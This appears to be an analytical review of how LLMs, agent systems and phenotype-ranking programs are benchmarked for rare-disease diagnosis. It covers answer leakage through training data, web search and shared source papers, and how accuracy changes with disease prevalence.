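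Combining the LLM's list with Phenomizer's raised Recall@1 to 21.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 5.2 points above the LLM alone. Across eight open models, the combined lists averaged about 20%, against 12.2% for Phenomizer alone. In these tests, Phenomizer worked without evidence that came only from the test patient's own case report. The gain suggests the two kinds of tool often succeed on different patients. The combination also keeps some of Phenomizer's transparency, since a clinician could inspect database evidence linking the patient's findings to the disease in 90.8% of the cases it got right. Combining the lists can't recover a disease that both missed.

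### How the description affects the score

Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*, found only small differences in LLM performance between ten languages, even though most medical text is in English. They generated the same description of each patient in every language, using translated HPO terms, for 4,917 Phenopacket Store cases covering 360 diseases. They then asked GPT-4o and Meditron3-70B for a list of diagnoses, with the disease names in English.

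GPT-4o had a Recall@1 of 19.9% in English, and its scores in the other languages ranged from 16.9% (Japanese) to 20.6% (Dutch). Its Recall@3 was 27.0% in English and between 25.4% and 28.6% in the other languages. Meditron3's Recall@10 was lowest in English, at 23.2%, and highest in Dutch, at 28.0%.

These percentages leave out cases in which GPT-4o gave no usable list. That happened once in English but 247 times in Japanese, and counting those cases as misses would lower the Japanese score from 16.9% to 16.1%. The descriptions consisted of standard terms that medical experts had translated or checked, so they were tidier than a doctor's notes. The study shows that the models can recognise those terms in ten languages, but abbreviations and informal wording in Japanese or Turkish records could still cause errors.

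The choice of findings matters much more. Reese and colleagues cite a study of 63 genetic conditions in which researchers described each condition by two to five characteristic findings, much as a textbook would. LLMs ranked the right disease in the top ten in 81% to 89% of those cases, while the best LLM did so for 36.8% of the patients from published reports. Real patients often lack some of the characteristic findings and have others that the disease does not explain.

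Vague findings make the task harder too. In *GraphRareBench*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) built artificial cases from disease profiles, with at most four findings each. They replaced nearly every finding with the next broader HPO term, as if a doctor had written "cataract" instead of "polar cataract". For each of 237 test cases, every tool ranked a fixed set of candidates, typically 69. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an MRR of 0.31 with the original terms and 0.25 with the broader ones.

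Exomiser and LIRICAL scored 0.32 and 0.50 with the broad terms. Both had an advantage, though, because the cases came from the same kind of curated profiles that these programs use.

Recall@10 doesn't measure whether similar but wrong diseases rank above the right one. In the artificial cases, Guo and colleagues labelled some of the candidates as look-alikes, for example because they shared many findings or a gene with the right disease. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked the right disease in its first ten, at least one look-alike ranked higher 43.7% of the time. A doctor working down the list would have had to rule out the look-alike first.

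### Before and after the deciding tests

A case report usually follows the patient from the first symptoms to the confirmed diagnosis, so researchers must decide where to cut the report off. RareArena, which Chen and others described in *The Lancet Digital Health*, uses two cut-off points. Its cases come from reports in PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers.

The screening task has 49,760 cases of 4,597 diseases. The text of each case stops before any test that could confirm the diagnosis, such as genome sequencing or a test for a rare infection. The confirmation task has 22,901 cases of 3,522 diseases. Here the text continues until just before the diagnosis, so it can include the results of those tests. If sequencing results in the text identify a harmful variant in a particular gene, the model may only have to match that gene to its disease.

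*RareLens* also tests models at two stages, dividing each patient's record into visits. At the first visit, models receive the patient's history and examination findings. At the follow-up visit, they also receive laboratory and imaging results. The table gives Recall@1, then Recall@5, for each stage.

| Test set | Model | Early stage | Later stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| RareArena | GPT-4o | 33.1%, 56.9% | 64.2%, 85.9% |
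| RareLens dataset | GPT-5 | 57.1%, 72.3% | 81.0%, 91.9% |
| RareLens dataset | RareLens | 65.5%, 79.6% | 88.4%, 96.1% |

Later information raised Recall@1 by 23 to 31 points, far more than the 8-point gap between RareLens and GPT-5 at the first visit. Part of the rise in RareArena may come from differences between the cases in its two tasks. The early score is the better guide for a doctor who wants help deciding which tests to order, because a high later score may come from results that would have led the doctor to the diagnosis anyway.

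GPT-4o had the highest scores of the ten LLMs tested on RareArena, but it also marked the answers, including its own. Its marks for the first entry agreed closely with those of two clinicians, so any bias towards its own answers probably had little effect on Recall@1.

Chen and colleagues later tested newer models on RareArena's screening task. They measured a Recall@5 of 42.5% for RaDaR, 38.4% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 35.5% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 56.9% for GPT-4o in the earlier test. The two sets of scores don't show which model is better, because Chen and colleagues used their stricter rule for parent diseases, took no more than three cases of each disease and did not run GPT-4o under these conditions.

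*RareLens* describes a system that combines the answers of several LLMs. At the first visit, the models together proposed an average of 26.7 different diseases for each patient, and any two lists of five typically shared only one or two. A machine-learning step trained on past cases weighs these suggestions and produces a single list. At the first visit, RareLens ranked the right disease first in 15.3% of the cases that at least ten of the individual models had got wrong. Its lead over GPT-5 may be partly due to training on cases from the same dataset as the test cases.

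That dataset contains 157,525 cases from published reports and American hospital records. The July 2026 paper calls it RarelensBench. It has also been called RareBench, but it is different from the RareBench released in 2024, a much smaller collection that other researchers use.

Of the 157,525 patients, 42,836 (27%) have a rare disease, compared with an estimated 3.5% to 5.9% of the general population. The rest were included to test a screening step, which decides whether a patient is likely to have any rare disease. Of the patients it flagged, 81.8% did have one. If only 4% of the patients tested had a rare disease and the step were otherwise just as accurate, that share would fall to about a third.

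### Averages over several collections

The main diagnostic test in RareBench (2024) has about 1,200 patients from five sources. More than half come from RAMEDIS, the collection of metabolic diseases. The other four sources have between 40 and 370 cases each, and the largest of these is the set of published cases first used to test LIRICAL. Chen and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b had the highest Recall@5 on RareBench, at 55.0%, just ahead of RaDaR at 53.9%. LIRICAL had the highest Recall@1 of all the tools, including the LLMs, so the choice of k again affects which kind of tool looks better.

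DeepRare, the agent system from Zhao and colleagues, has some of the highest scores on these patients. Its developers tested it on four of the RareBench sources and three other public collections. When it was given findings but no genetic data, its Recall@1 averaged 57.18% and its Recall@3 averaged 65.25%. The next best system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, averaged 33.39% for Recall@1.

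The averages hide large differences between the collections. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepRare's Recall@1 was 78% on MME, which has 40 cases from research papers, and 74% on MyGene2, which has 146 cases uploaded by scientists or patients. On MIMIC-IV-Rare, which has 1,875 cases from a Boston hospital, Recall@1 was 29%. The overall average apparently gives each collection equal weight, regardless of size. The plain average of these three scores is 60%, but DeepRare ranked the right disease first for only about 33% of the patients in the three collections combined.

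Zhao and colleagues conclude that LLM-based systems consistently outperform traditional tools. Their tests on findings alone included only two traditional programs, PhenoBrain and PubCaseFinder, and left out LIRICAL and Exomiser. The results support the conclusion for those two programs, but not in every collection. On MME, PubCaseFinder came second to DeepRare, ahead of all the LLMs.

DeepRare's lead was smaller on diseases with few test cases. It had a Recall@1 above 80% for 31.8% of diseases with ten cases or fewer, compared with 26.6% for DeepSeek-R1. For a disease with five cases or fewer, a tool could exceed 80% only if it ranked the correct diagnosis first in every case. Results also varied by body system, from 31% for diseases of the lungs to 66% for those of the kidneys and urinary tract.

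When DeepRare's first entry was wrong, the next two contained the right disease less than a fifth of the time. On average, the right disease was first in about 57 of every 100 cases, second or third in another 8, and missing from the top three in the remaining 35. LabMedica's *AI Model Outperforms Clinicians in Rare Disease Detection* made the shortlists sound more reliable, saying that the correct diagnosis was "usually" among the top three even when DeepRare was not right at the first attempt. DeepRare did better in the hospital comparison that the article covered, but even there, when the first entry was wrong, the next four contained the right disease only about 40% of the time.

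### The pooled estimate

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined 19 results from 15 studies, covering 39,529 cases. The pooled Recall@1 was 43.3% (95% confidence interval 35.1% to 51.6%). More than half of the results came from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so the estimate mainly describes older models.

Nearly all the variation in the individual results came from real differences between the studies rather than from chance (I² = 99.6%). The range in which a new result is likely to fall is much wider than the confidence interval, which describes only the uncertainty about the average. The variance reported in the meta-analysis implies that a new study of the same kind could find a Recall@1 anywhere from roughly 10% to 80%.

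A hospital therefore can't use 43.3% as a forecast. Its result would depend on the system it chose, the diseases its patients had and the quality of their records, all of which varied across the results in the average. Nguyen and colleagues call the estimate a descriptive summary and rate all 19 results at high risk of bias. None of the studies followed new patients to see how a system performed in practice.

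The meta-analysis also compares LLMs working alone with augmented systems, which search for information, reason in several steps as agents, or have extra training for the task. The pooled Recall@1 was 35.4% for LLMs alone and 52.5% for augmented systems. Since the two groups were often tested on different patients, some of the 17-point gap may come from the choice of cases. Four papers provide better evidence because they tested both kinds of system on the same cases. The augmented system scored higher in all four, by 4.5 to 36 points.

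Fine-tuning may help only with diseases in the training data. One fine-tuned system, MINT, had a Recall@1 of 47.6% for diseases in its training set and 7.0% for other diseases. An LLM that could retrieve information did better on those other diseases, at 13.8%. Another fine-tuned system, RareSeek, scored 68.4% on data from the institution where it was trained and 39.2% on RareBench. A hospital whose patients have diseases missing from the training data could benefit much less than the pooled comparison suggests.

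### What solved, published cases can show

Published cases are well suited to comparing tools, as long as every tool gets the same patients, information and scoring rule. Researchers can also measure the effect of changing one thing at a time, such as the language or the precision of the findings. Only published reports are varied enough to test tools on thousands of diseases. RareArena's screening task covers 4,597 diseases, while the four hospital collections that Chen and colleagues gathered had 334 patients in total.

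The number of cases can make the results look more precise than they are. Reese and colleagues had about seven patients per publication, and patients in the same paper often have the same disease and sometimes belong to the same family. If a tool finds the right diagnosis for one of them, it will probably find it for the others. Jiang and colleagues therefore resampled whole publications, not individual patients, to calculate the uncertainty in their Phenopacket Store results.

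A published case is also likely to be easier to diagnose than the same patient was at the first appointment. Doctors write the report after they know the diagnosis, so they can tell which findings mattered and leave out some that did not. Zhao and colleagues consider cases from research papers relatively easy because they are often typical and well documented. DeepRare scored 78% on MME and 29% on the Boston hospital's records, which is consistent with that, although the two collections also differ in which diseases they include.

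Jiang and colleagues note in their study of confidence scores that Phenopacket Store always contains the right diagnosis, so solved cases like these cannot show whether a tool can detect when it has no good answer. The case reports are also public, and many were available before the tools were built, so a tool may have had access to the answer before the test.

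## How much of the score comes from leaked answers

A tool can diagnose a published case correctly because it already has information about that patient, a problem researchers call leakage. The case report may be in an LLM's training text, or an agent system may find it by searching during the test. A phenotype ranker may compare the patient with a disease profile that curators wrote partly from the same report. Leakage makes the score a poor guide to performance on new patients, about whom nothing has been published. The best measurements so far are for phenotype rankers, and they show that leakage can account for most of a score.

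### Case reports in an LLM's training text

Developers train LLMs on huge collections of text, which can include medical papers. Suppose doctors had published a report on the boy with developmental delay, rod-cone dystrophy and polar cataract. Training a model on it would adjust the model's weights to predict the report's words, including the disease's name, which follows the list of findings. If researchers later gave the model the same three findings, it might name the disease because of that one report, without having learned what the disease usually looks like. It could do so without repeating any of the report's sentences, so checking its answers for copied text would not expose the leak.

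Researchers seldom know which reports a model's training text contained. Chen and colleagues, whose test cases came partly from public reports, could not rule out contamination, and they recommend testing future tools on unpublished patients from several hospitals. Phenopacket Store probably limits the problem by giving the model a list of standard terms instead of the report's wording. The best LLMs without extra tools rank the right disease first for only 20% to 24% of Phenopacket Store's patients, so they evidently don't recall most of the reports, even if their training text included them.

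Nguyen and colleagues rated all 19 results in their meta-analysis at high risk of bias. They judged seven areas, including the choice of patients, leakage and reproducibility, and a high rating in any one was enough to make the overall rating high. For leakage alone, 18 of the 19 results were rated high. A high leakage rating means that the test cases could have been in the training data, not that anyone found them there, so it doesn't show how many points leakage added.

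The exception was MAC, a system of several conversing LLM agents, whose 302 test cases came from reports dated after 2022. LLMs working alone had a Recall@1 of 16% to 20% on those cases, while the best ones had 32% to 46% on RareBench. Leakage could produce such a gap, and the two collections have similar shares of diseases rarer than 1 per million. But almost every disease in the MAC set appears only once, while RareBench has several patients for many diseases.

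A cleaner test would compare one model's results on cases published before and after its training data ends. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* describes such a comparison for cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The researchers ran each model 20 times on each case and calculated how often the right diagnosis appeared anywhere in the list. They compared the average for cases published by the end of the model's stated cutoff month with the average for later ones. Even a clear difference might not come from leaked answers, since the later cases might be harder. With about 60 cases from all of medicine, the comparison could detect only a large effect, and it would provide little evidence about rare diseases. Researchers could run the same comparison on Phenopacket Store, which records the source publication of every case.

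### Diseases in the training set

A model can also benefit from training on other patients with the same disease. This is ordinary learning, not a leaked answer, but it makes a score misleading if most of the diseases in the test were also in the training set. *Multimodal Integrated Knowledge Transfer to Large Language Models through Preference Optimization* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in MINT, the fine-tuned system that scored very differently on familiar and unfamiliar diseases.

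The developers started with a model trained on patients' facial photographs and clinical information. For each of 6,522 training cases, this model produced a list of likely diseases and a list of unlikely ones, and the developers trained a small LLM to prefer the likely ones. They then tested the LLM on 5,980 clinical notes generated from phenopackets, alongside a system that looked diseases up in OMIM and the HPO.

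| Test cases | MINT, Recall@1 | Look-up system, Recall@1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,638 cases of 72 diseases in MINT's training set | 47.6% | 26.5% |
| 4,342 cases of 396 other diseases | 7.0% | 13.8% |

On the 396 other diseases, the look-up system's score also fell by about half, which suggests that these diseases are harder for reasons unrelated to MINT's training. But MINT's score fell by 85%, and 377 of these diseases had never appeared in its training lists, as either likely or unlikely diagnoses.

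MINT would have scored about 18% if its developers had pooled all the notes, and 48% if they had tested only the diseases it was trained on. A hospital could not tell from either figure that MINT finds about one in 14 of the diseases it was not trained on. The developers recommend combining MINT with a look-up system for those diseases.

### Case reports found by an agent's search

If a test patient comes from a published report, an agent system can find the answer during the test, even if the report appeared after the LLM's training ended. The system turns the patient's findings into a search query, opens some of the resulting pages and extracts what seems relevant. An unusual combination of findings makes a good query, so the results may include the patient's own report, often with the diagnosis in its title for the agent to copy.

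Zhao and colleagues tested DeepRare partly on cases from published papers. In such a test, the agent could retrieve a patient's own report unless the researchers block it. Retrieving published reports can't easily explain why DeepRare ranked the correct diagnosis first (Recall@1) for 58% of 975 newly collected records from a Shanghai hospital.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues audited agents on six sets of medical questions, though not on ranked lists of rare diseases. They mainly studied Tongyi Deep Research, an open system whose logs show every query and page. They distinguished between search results that only pointed to a benchmark or exam site, pages that contained the question's text, and pages that also contained the answer. An LLM judge identified the pages with answers. People checked its positive findings on two of the sets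 and found that 95% and 100% were correct. On one of those sets, they also found that the judge had caught 83% of the leaks.

The agent found pages with the answers to 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set that many websites have copied, but to only 1% of those in MedXpertQA. The researchers estimate that leakage raised scores by up to 4%. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent, opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from another widely copied set.

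How much of the benefit of searching could come from leaked answers depends on the test. On MedXpertQA, turning on web search raised accuracy from 28.5% to 40.6%. The agent found leaked answers to 23 of the 2,450 questions, so leaks could account for at most 1 of the 12 points, unless the judge missed many of them. On MedMCQA, search added 15 points, and the 24% of questions with exposed answers could account for all of them.

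Rare-disease cases may leak more or less often than exam questions, because fewer websites copy them but each has a source paper that gives the diagnosis. The audit recommends running agents in an isolated environment, publishing their search logs and keeping some test cases private. In a test on Phenopacket Store, researchers could also block each patient's source paper and check the logs for it. They would still have to look for reviews and other articles that describe the same patient.

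### One paper behind both the patient and the profile

The disease profiles in phenotype rankers come from the same papers as many of the test patients, although the rankers don't train on case reports or search the web. Suppose a paper describes the boy and two other children with disease A. Curators turn the boy's findings into a phenopacket and add the paper's findings to the profile of disease A, recording polar cataract in one patient out of three. When researchers test Phenomizer on the boy, it matches his polar cataract to an entry that exists because he has one. The program is then partly comparing the boy with himself, even though it works as designed and its input doesn't contain his diagnosis.

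Jiang and colleagues could measure this overlap because Phenopacket Store and the profiles both record their sources. In 74.6% of 10,348 cases, the correct disease's profile cited the paper that described the patient. On average, that paper was the only source for 33.6% of the profile, and in 19.6% of the cases it was the only source for the whole profile.

To correct for the overlap, the researchers removed the evidence that came only from the test patient's paper. For a patient from paper p, they deleted a profile entry e if

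refs(e) = {p}

where refs(e) is the set of papers cited for that entry. If another paper had also reported polar cataract in disease A, the entry stayed. Entries with no recorded source stayed too. The researchers then rebuilt the profiles, adding the broader HPO terms above each remaining entry, and ran the same programs over all the candidate diseases again. For Phenomizer, they kept every finding's information content at its original value, so that the test measured only the loss of evidence from paper p.

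The table shows the results for the 2,227 test cases.

| Program | Recall@1, full profiles | Recall@1, corrected profiles | Drop in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenomizer | 44.8% | 12.2% | 32.6 (26.1 to 40.2) |
| LIRICAL | 48.7% | 17.2% | 31.4 (24.8 to 38.7) |

With corrected profiles, Phenomizer lost nearly three-quarters of its correct first entries, and LIRICAL lost nearly two-thirds. Rerunning the programs did not cause the drop. LIRICAL produced the same rankings in the 739 cases with nothing to delete. Phenomizer relies on random samples, but its scores varied little across four complete runs, from 44.8% to 45.2% with full profiles and from 12.2% to 13.1% with corrected ones.

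### Whether the source of the entries matters

Deleting any part of a profile might make a disease harder to find. To test this, Jiang and colleagues paired each deleted entry with another from the same profile that had support from other papers. They matched the pairs on information content, depth in the HPO hierarchy, broad type of abnormality and how much the entry added to the profile. They found enough matches for 597 cases. Deleting the entries that came from the patient's own paper lowered Phenomizer's Recall@1 from 42.4% to 19.4%. Deleting the same number of matched entries left it almost unchanged at 43.1%.

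Losing entries in general therefore doesn't explain the drop. But the researchers deliberately did not match the entries on whether the patient had the finding. The entry from the boy's own paper might be polar cataract, while its match might be an equally unusual eye abnormality that he doesn't have. Deleting the match would have little effect on his result, so the control can't separate the effect of an entry's source from the effect of its fit with the patient. Some of the deleted entries may be facts about the disease that would help diagnose other patients too.

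The correction also left some diseases with no profile. This affected 510 of the 2,227 cases, where Recall@1 fell from 70.4% to zero. In the other 1,717 cases, the profile kept some independent evidence, and Recall@1 fell from 37.2% to 15.8%. About half of the correct first-place diagnoses that Phenomizer lost were in the 510 cases.

The zero is a poor forecast for future patients, because a doctor who sees the next patient with a disease known from only one paper can use the profile based on that paper. The original 70.4% isn't a good forecast either, because Phenomizer compared patients with summaries of their own reports. The 1,717 cases are more informative, and the score fell by more than half even on those.

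When a paper describes several patients, deleting its evidence also removes what doctors learned from the other patients. Jiang and colleagues therefore looked separately at 135 test cases whose papers had supplied only one patient to Phenopacket Store. Recall@1 still fell by 21 points, from 55.6% to 34.8%, when that evidence was deleted, so the effect doesn't depend on papers with many test patients. However, some of these papers may describe other people who are not in Phenopacket Store.

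### What the correction may leave behind

An entry can remain after the correction because two papers support it, even if the same curator extracted it from both. In their study of confidence scores, Jiang and colleagues found that one curator's account had created 98.7% of the Phenopacket Store records and contributed about 21,800 entries to the disease profiles. The patients' records and the profiles may therefore reflect the same curator's choices about which findings to record and how to code them.

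The researchers tried a stricter rule on their own simple phenotype ranker, using patients whose diseases affect fewer than 10 people per million. Recall@1 was 49.4% with full profiles and 25.6% when they deleted entries supported only by the patient's paper. Under the stricter rule, they deleted every entry that the paper supported, even if other papers agreed, and Recall@1 fell to 5.2%. This rule removes well-established facts along with leaked ones, so 5.2% probably understates how well the ranker would do without leaked facts.

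As a check, the same ranker was tested on 243 patients with similarly rare diseases, whose records came from three groups unconnected with Phenopacket Store. Its Recall@1 was 23.0% (95% confidence interval 14.7% to 32.7%), close to the result of the milder correction. However, the scores for the three groups ranged from 0% to 53.8%, so the average could be very different with another mix of hospitals.

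### Do phenotype rankers still beat LLMs?

With full profiles, Phenomizer scored 44.8%, far above DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 16.6%, but with corrected profiles it fell behind, at 12.2%. LIRICAL's corrected score of 17.2% was about level with the LLM's. Jiang and colleagues also tested eight open LLMs, which scored between 2.0% and 17.9%. Phenomizer's corrected score was higher than five of theirs. Correcting the profiles removed the rankers' large lead, but these results don't show that LLMs are generally better.

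They also leave Exomiser's lead in the test by Reese and colleagues uncertain. That lead was 12 points at first place, so a drop half as large as Phenomizer's would reverse it. But nobody ran the correction on Exomiser in that experiment. Exomiser also uses evidence from animals and interacting proteins, which might make it less dependent on the entries from a patient's own paper. In their preprint, Reese and colleagues discuss incomplete patient records and the lack of fine-tuning as limitations, but not the overlap with disease profiles or the LLMs' training data.

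The corrected comparison may be unfair to the rankers. The researchers could remove a patient's paper from the profiles but not from an LLM's training data. If the LLM benefited from that paper, its score is still too high, while the ranker has lost some legitimate information along with the leaked evidence.

Jiang and colleagues also selected cases instead of deleting entries, choosing 2,441 patients with diseases rarer than 10 per million for whom none of the matching profile entries cited the patient's own paper. Their ranker scored 9.7% on these patients, compared with 19.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Across all patients with such rare diseases, the ranker had been slightly ahead, at 25.4% against 22.4%. This suggests that overlap had helped the ranker, but the selected patients' diseases also had much shorter profiles, averaging 40 terms instead of 84, which would have made them harder for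 the ranker even without leakage.

The overlap varies greatly between collections. It affected 52% of the cases first used to test LIRICAL, but only 0.8% of the RareArena screening cases that Jiang and colleagues could check. The LIRICAL cases form part of RareBench, so the overlap may partly explain LIRICAL's high Recall@1 there. RareArena would therefore be better for comparing rankers, although its cases also come from public papers, so LLMs may have seen them in training.

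The patients' findings may also hint at the diagnosis. The researchers removed disease names, genes and source details from the records, and confirmed that their checks would catch a planted disease name. Even so, in 34.7% of cases, one of the patient's findings shared a word with the name of the right disease. An LLM could use this clue, but a ranker that compares HPO codes could not. The overlap isn't leakage, because a new patient's doctors would often have the same clue.

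### The combined ranker after the correction

Jiang and colleagues combined Phenomizer's corrected list with DeepSeek-V4-Flash's and got a Recall@1 of 21.8%, higher than for either list alone. They weighted the two lists with a network they had trained on other LLMs, so it had not been fitted to DeepSeek's answers.

The correction weakened Phenomizer, but two further tests suggest that this was not the only reason the LLM helped. Averaged over the eight open LLMs, combining the lists raised Recall@1 from 44.8% to 52.6% with full profiles, and from 15.8% to 26.0% in the 1,717 cases that kept independent evidence after the correction.

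Leakage through the LLMs' training text could still contribute to the gain. The open LLMs ranked the right disease first in 18.3% of the cases that the corrected Phenomizer got wrong. Some of those successes may come from case reports the LLMs were trained on, which would supply information that the researchers had removed from the profiles. The experiment doesn't show how often this happened.

The source of a first entry also affects how far a clinician can trust it. The LLM can add diseases from outside Phenomizer's first 100. These made up 18.0% of the combined ranker's first entries, and only 10.3% of them were right. When the combined ranker promoted a disease that Phenomizer had ranked second to tenth, it was right 52.7% of the time. A clinician can tell the two apart because only diseases in Phenomizer's first 100 come with a stored p-value and a list of matching findings.

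## Accuracy on commoner and rarer diseases

An average over thousands of cases can hide large differences between diseases. Doctors may most need help with diseases they have never seen, but a tool can score well on average by being accurate on the few diseases most written about in the medical literature. When researchers group test patients by how common their disease is, LLMs are much less accurate on the rarest diseases, while the accuracy of phenotype rankers falls less.

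### Scores by prevalence

Jiang and colleagues made this comparison in their study of confidence scores. They used prevalence figures from Orphanet to class each disease as ultra-rare (fewer than 10 people affected per million) or less rare. They then drew 2,000 patients from Phenopacket Store, 939 of them with ultra-rare diseases, and gave every tool the same HPO terms. The LLMs had to name five diseases, and Exomiser received no genetic data. They also tested their own ranker, which, like Phenomizer, gives more weight to unusual findings. Its profiles excluded evidence that came only from the patient's own publication.

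| Tool | Less rare, Recall@1 | Ultra-rare, Recall@1 | Less rare, Recall@5 | Ultra-rare, Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 4.6% | 43.2% | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% | 49.1% | 20.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% | 53.7% | 26.6% |
| Exomiser (ranking genes) | 21.2% | 13.3% | 42% | 28% |
| The researchers' ranker | 31.4% | 25.6% | – | – |

Llama-3.1-8B did better on ultra-rare diseases than the other seven small open LLMs in the test, which scored between 0.7% and 4.3%. The fall in accuracy is even steeper across finer prevalence classes. Qwen2.5-VL-32B ranked the right disease first for 45.8% of patients whose disease affects 10 to 90 people per million, 18.2% at 1 to 9 per million and 0.4% below 1 per million. The researchers' ranker scored 34.0%, 26.7% and 25.2% on the same classes. Its decline from less-rare to ultra-rare diseases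 was small enough to be due to chance.

Some of the figures in the table are not directly comparable. Exomiser had to rank the right gene first among about 20,000, while the other tools had to name the disease. Exomiser's profiles also still contained evidence from the patients' own papers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning returned a usable list for only 849 of the 939 ultra-rare patients, and the other 90 were harder cases. Counting those 90 as failures would lower its Recall@1 from 22.4% to about 20%.

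The ranker's accuracy showed no clear decline on rarer diseases, but how accurate it is remains less certain. With uncorrected profiles, it scored 41.9% on less-rare diseases and 49.4% on ultra-rare ones, so leakage made the rarer diseases look easier. Under the stricter correction for leakage, which probably removes too much, it scored 6.1% and 5.2%. The two groups were still close, but the ranker fell well behind DeepSeek-V4-Pro and was about level with the best small LLMs. It is therefore unclear from these results whether the ranker or the best LLM is more accurate on ultra-rare diseases.

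### How a few diseases shape the average

The less-rare group in Phenopacket Store has 1,167 patients but only 81 diseases. Neurofibromatosis type 1 accounts for 405 of the patients, and the five diseases with the most patients make up about 60% of the group. An LLM that diagnosed every neurofibromatosis case correctly and no others would still score 35%. The ultra-rare group is more varied, with 291 diseases, none accounting for more than a tenth of its patients.

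Jiang and colleagues also calculated scores that give every disease equal weight. The small LLMs' Recall@1 on less-rare diseases then fell from about 40% to about 10%, while on ultra-rare diseases it stayed between 1.3% and 4.9%. The ratio of less-rare to ultra-rare recall, which had been 9 to 25 for most models, shrank to 2 to 6. The ranker had done better on less-rare diseases, but with equal weighting it did better on ultra-rare ones (23.3%, compared with 12.7% on less-rare ones). Much of the LLMs' apparent strength on less-rare diseases thus came from a few well-known conditions.

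Neither average predicts how accurate a tool would be in a hospital. Neurofibromatosis type 1 is relatively common for a rare disease, so an average should take its frequency into account. But the number of patients with each disease in Phenopacket Store depends on what doctors publish and curators record. About 37% of its patients have diseases that affect fewer than 1 person per million, whereas diseases at or below that prevalence accounted for less than 1% of rare-disease patients in the South African estimate. A hospital could estimate its own result by weighting a tool's score for each disease by how often that disease occurs there, although many diseases have too few test cases for a reliable score.

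Llama scored about 35 percentage points higher on less-rare diseases than on ultra-rare ones, whether only the first entry counted or the top five did (Recall@5). DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gap also stayed the same, at about 27 points. The ratio between Llama's two scores fell from 8.5 at first place to about 5 at Recall@5, which makes looking at five entries seem more helpful than it was. Exomiser roughly doubled its score in both groups, because more of its right answers were just below first place. A doctor who read five entries instead of one would therefore gain much more from Exomiser's list than from Llama's.

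These comparisons also leave out about 4,400 patients, because Orphanet documents the prevalence of only 372 of the 780 diseases in the collection. Jiang and colleagues put patients with the other diseases in a separate group, where the ranker scored 18.0%, Exomiser scored 6.0%, and the LLMs did about as badly as on ultra-rare diseases. If they had counted these diseases as less rare, the LLMs' score on less-rare diseases would have been about 19% instead of about 40%, and the drop from less-rare to ultra-rare diseases would have looked much smaller.

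### Comparing whole benchmarks

Accuracy also tends to be higher on collections with a smaller share of ultra-rare diseases. In a meta-analysis, Nguyen and colleagues found a pooled Recall@1 of 21.7% on Phenopacket Store, where they classed 52.8% of the diseases as ultra-rare, and 52.0% on the RareBench released in 2024, where they classed 29.3% as ultra-rare. On a list of 66 rare diseases from China, where only 1.7% were ultra-rare, the best LLM without extra tools reached 64.5%.

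Their cutoff for ultra-rare disease is 1 per million, while Jiang and colleagues use 10 per million. The difference doesn't affect most of the ultra-rare patients in Phenopacket Store, because 79% of them have diseases below 1 per million. It could still change a tool's score considerably, since Qwen2.5-VL-32B's score fell from 18.2% to 0.4% between the two classes.

Nguyen and colleagues made this comparison only after their planned comparisons, by type of system and type of input, left most of the variation unexplained, and they called the result exploratory. The Phenopacket Store figure pools only two results, whose cases overlap, and the RareBench figure pools six, some of them from systems with search or other additions. A difference in tools could therefore explain some of the 30-point gap, but probably not all of it, since the best LLMs working alone scored 20% to 24% on Phenopacket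 Store and 32% to 46% on RareBench.

The 52.8% estimate is also uncertain because the researchers could match only 49.1% of Phenopacket Store's diseases to Orphanet. It covers only those diseases, and depending on the rest, the true share could be anywhere from about 26% to 77%. For RareBench, they matched about nine in ten diseases.

Other comparisons in the same paper suggest that prevalence only partly explains differences in accuracy. For example, a larger share of ultra-rare diseases can't explain LLMs' low scores on the MAC cases. Two of RareBench's sources, MME and the LIRICAL cases, have the same median prevalence of 0.5 per million, yet DeepRare scored 14 points higher on MME. Collections also differ in how often they repeat diseases, the quality of their records and the extent of leakage. The comparison by Jiang and colleagues is stronger evidence about prevalence because it uses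 cases from a single collection.

### Why LLMs do worse on the rarest diseases

The most obvious explanation is that LLMs were trained on less text about these diseases. RareArena provides evidence for this. Jiang and colleagues report that accuracy on it did not decline as prevalence fell, but varied with the number of times PubMed mentioned a disease. RareArena's cases came from the literature that LLMs train on, so even a disease with very few patients could be well represented in the training text.

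Jiang and colleagues tried to separate the two factors by comparing diseases that had the same number of patients in Phenopacket Store. About 95% of the accuracy gap between less-rare and ultra-rare diseases remained. When they paired individual diseases with similar numbers of patients, the gap was slightly larger than before, but they found only 13 pairs. They don't claim to have isolated an effect of prevalence, because they couldn't measure how much relevant text was in the models' training data.

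The number of curated patients is a weak substitute for that measurement. Two diseases might each have 20 patients in Phenopacket Store, while only one also appears in textbooks, reviews and leaflets for families. Prevalence also probably affects an LLM only through what people write, since the model learns about diseases from text. The remaining gap may therefore come mostly from differences in what has been written about the diseases.

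Results from larger models fit this explanation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash barely beat Llama-3.1-8B on less-rare diseases but scored more than three times as high on ultra-rare ones. A larger model can probably retain more facts that appear only a few times in its training text. OpenBioLLM, a medical model, scored 3.6% on ultra-rare diseases with 8 billion parameters and 6.7% with 70 billion. The smaller version did slightly worse than Llama-3.1-8B, a general model of similar size, so medical training alone did not help. The comparison did not include the strongest commercial models now available, which may have narrowed the gap further.

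An LLM may also be able to describe a disease and still fail to name it from a patient's findings. Groza, Marcello and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic assessment of large language models’ knowledge of rare diseases*, had LLMs write disease profiles. LIRICAL ranked diseases almost as well with those profiles as with curated ones, but the LLMs' direct diagnoses remained much less useful. Diagnosis may be harder because the model has to pick out one disease from thousands, whereas a request for a profile gives it the name. If so, using an LLM to fill gaps in a ranker's database could work better than asking it for the diagnosis.

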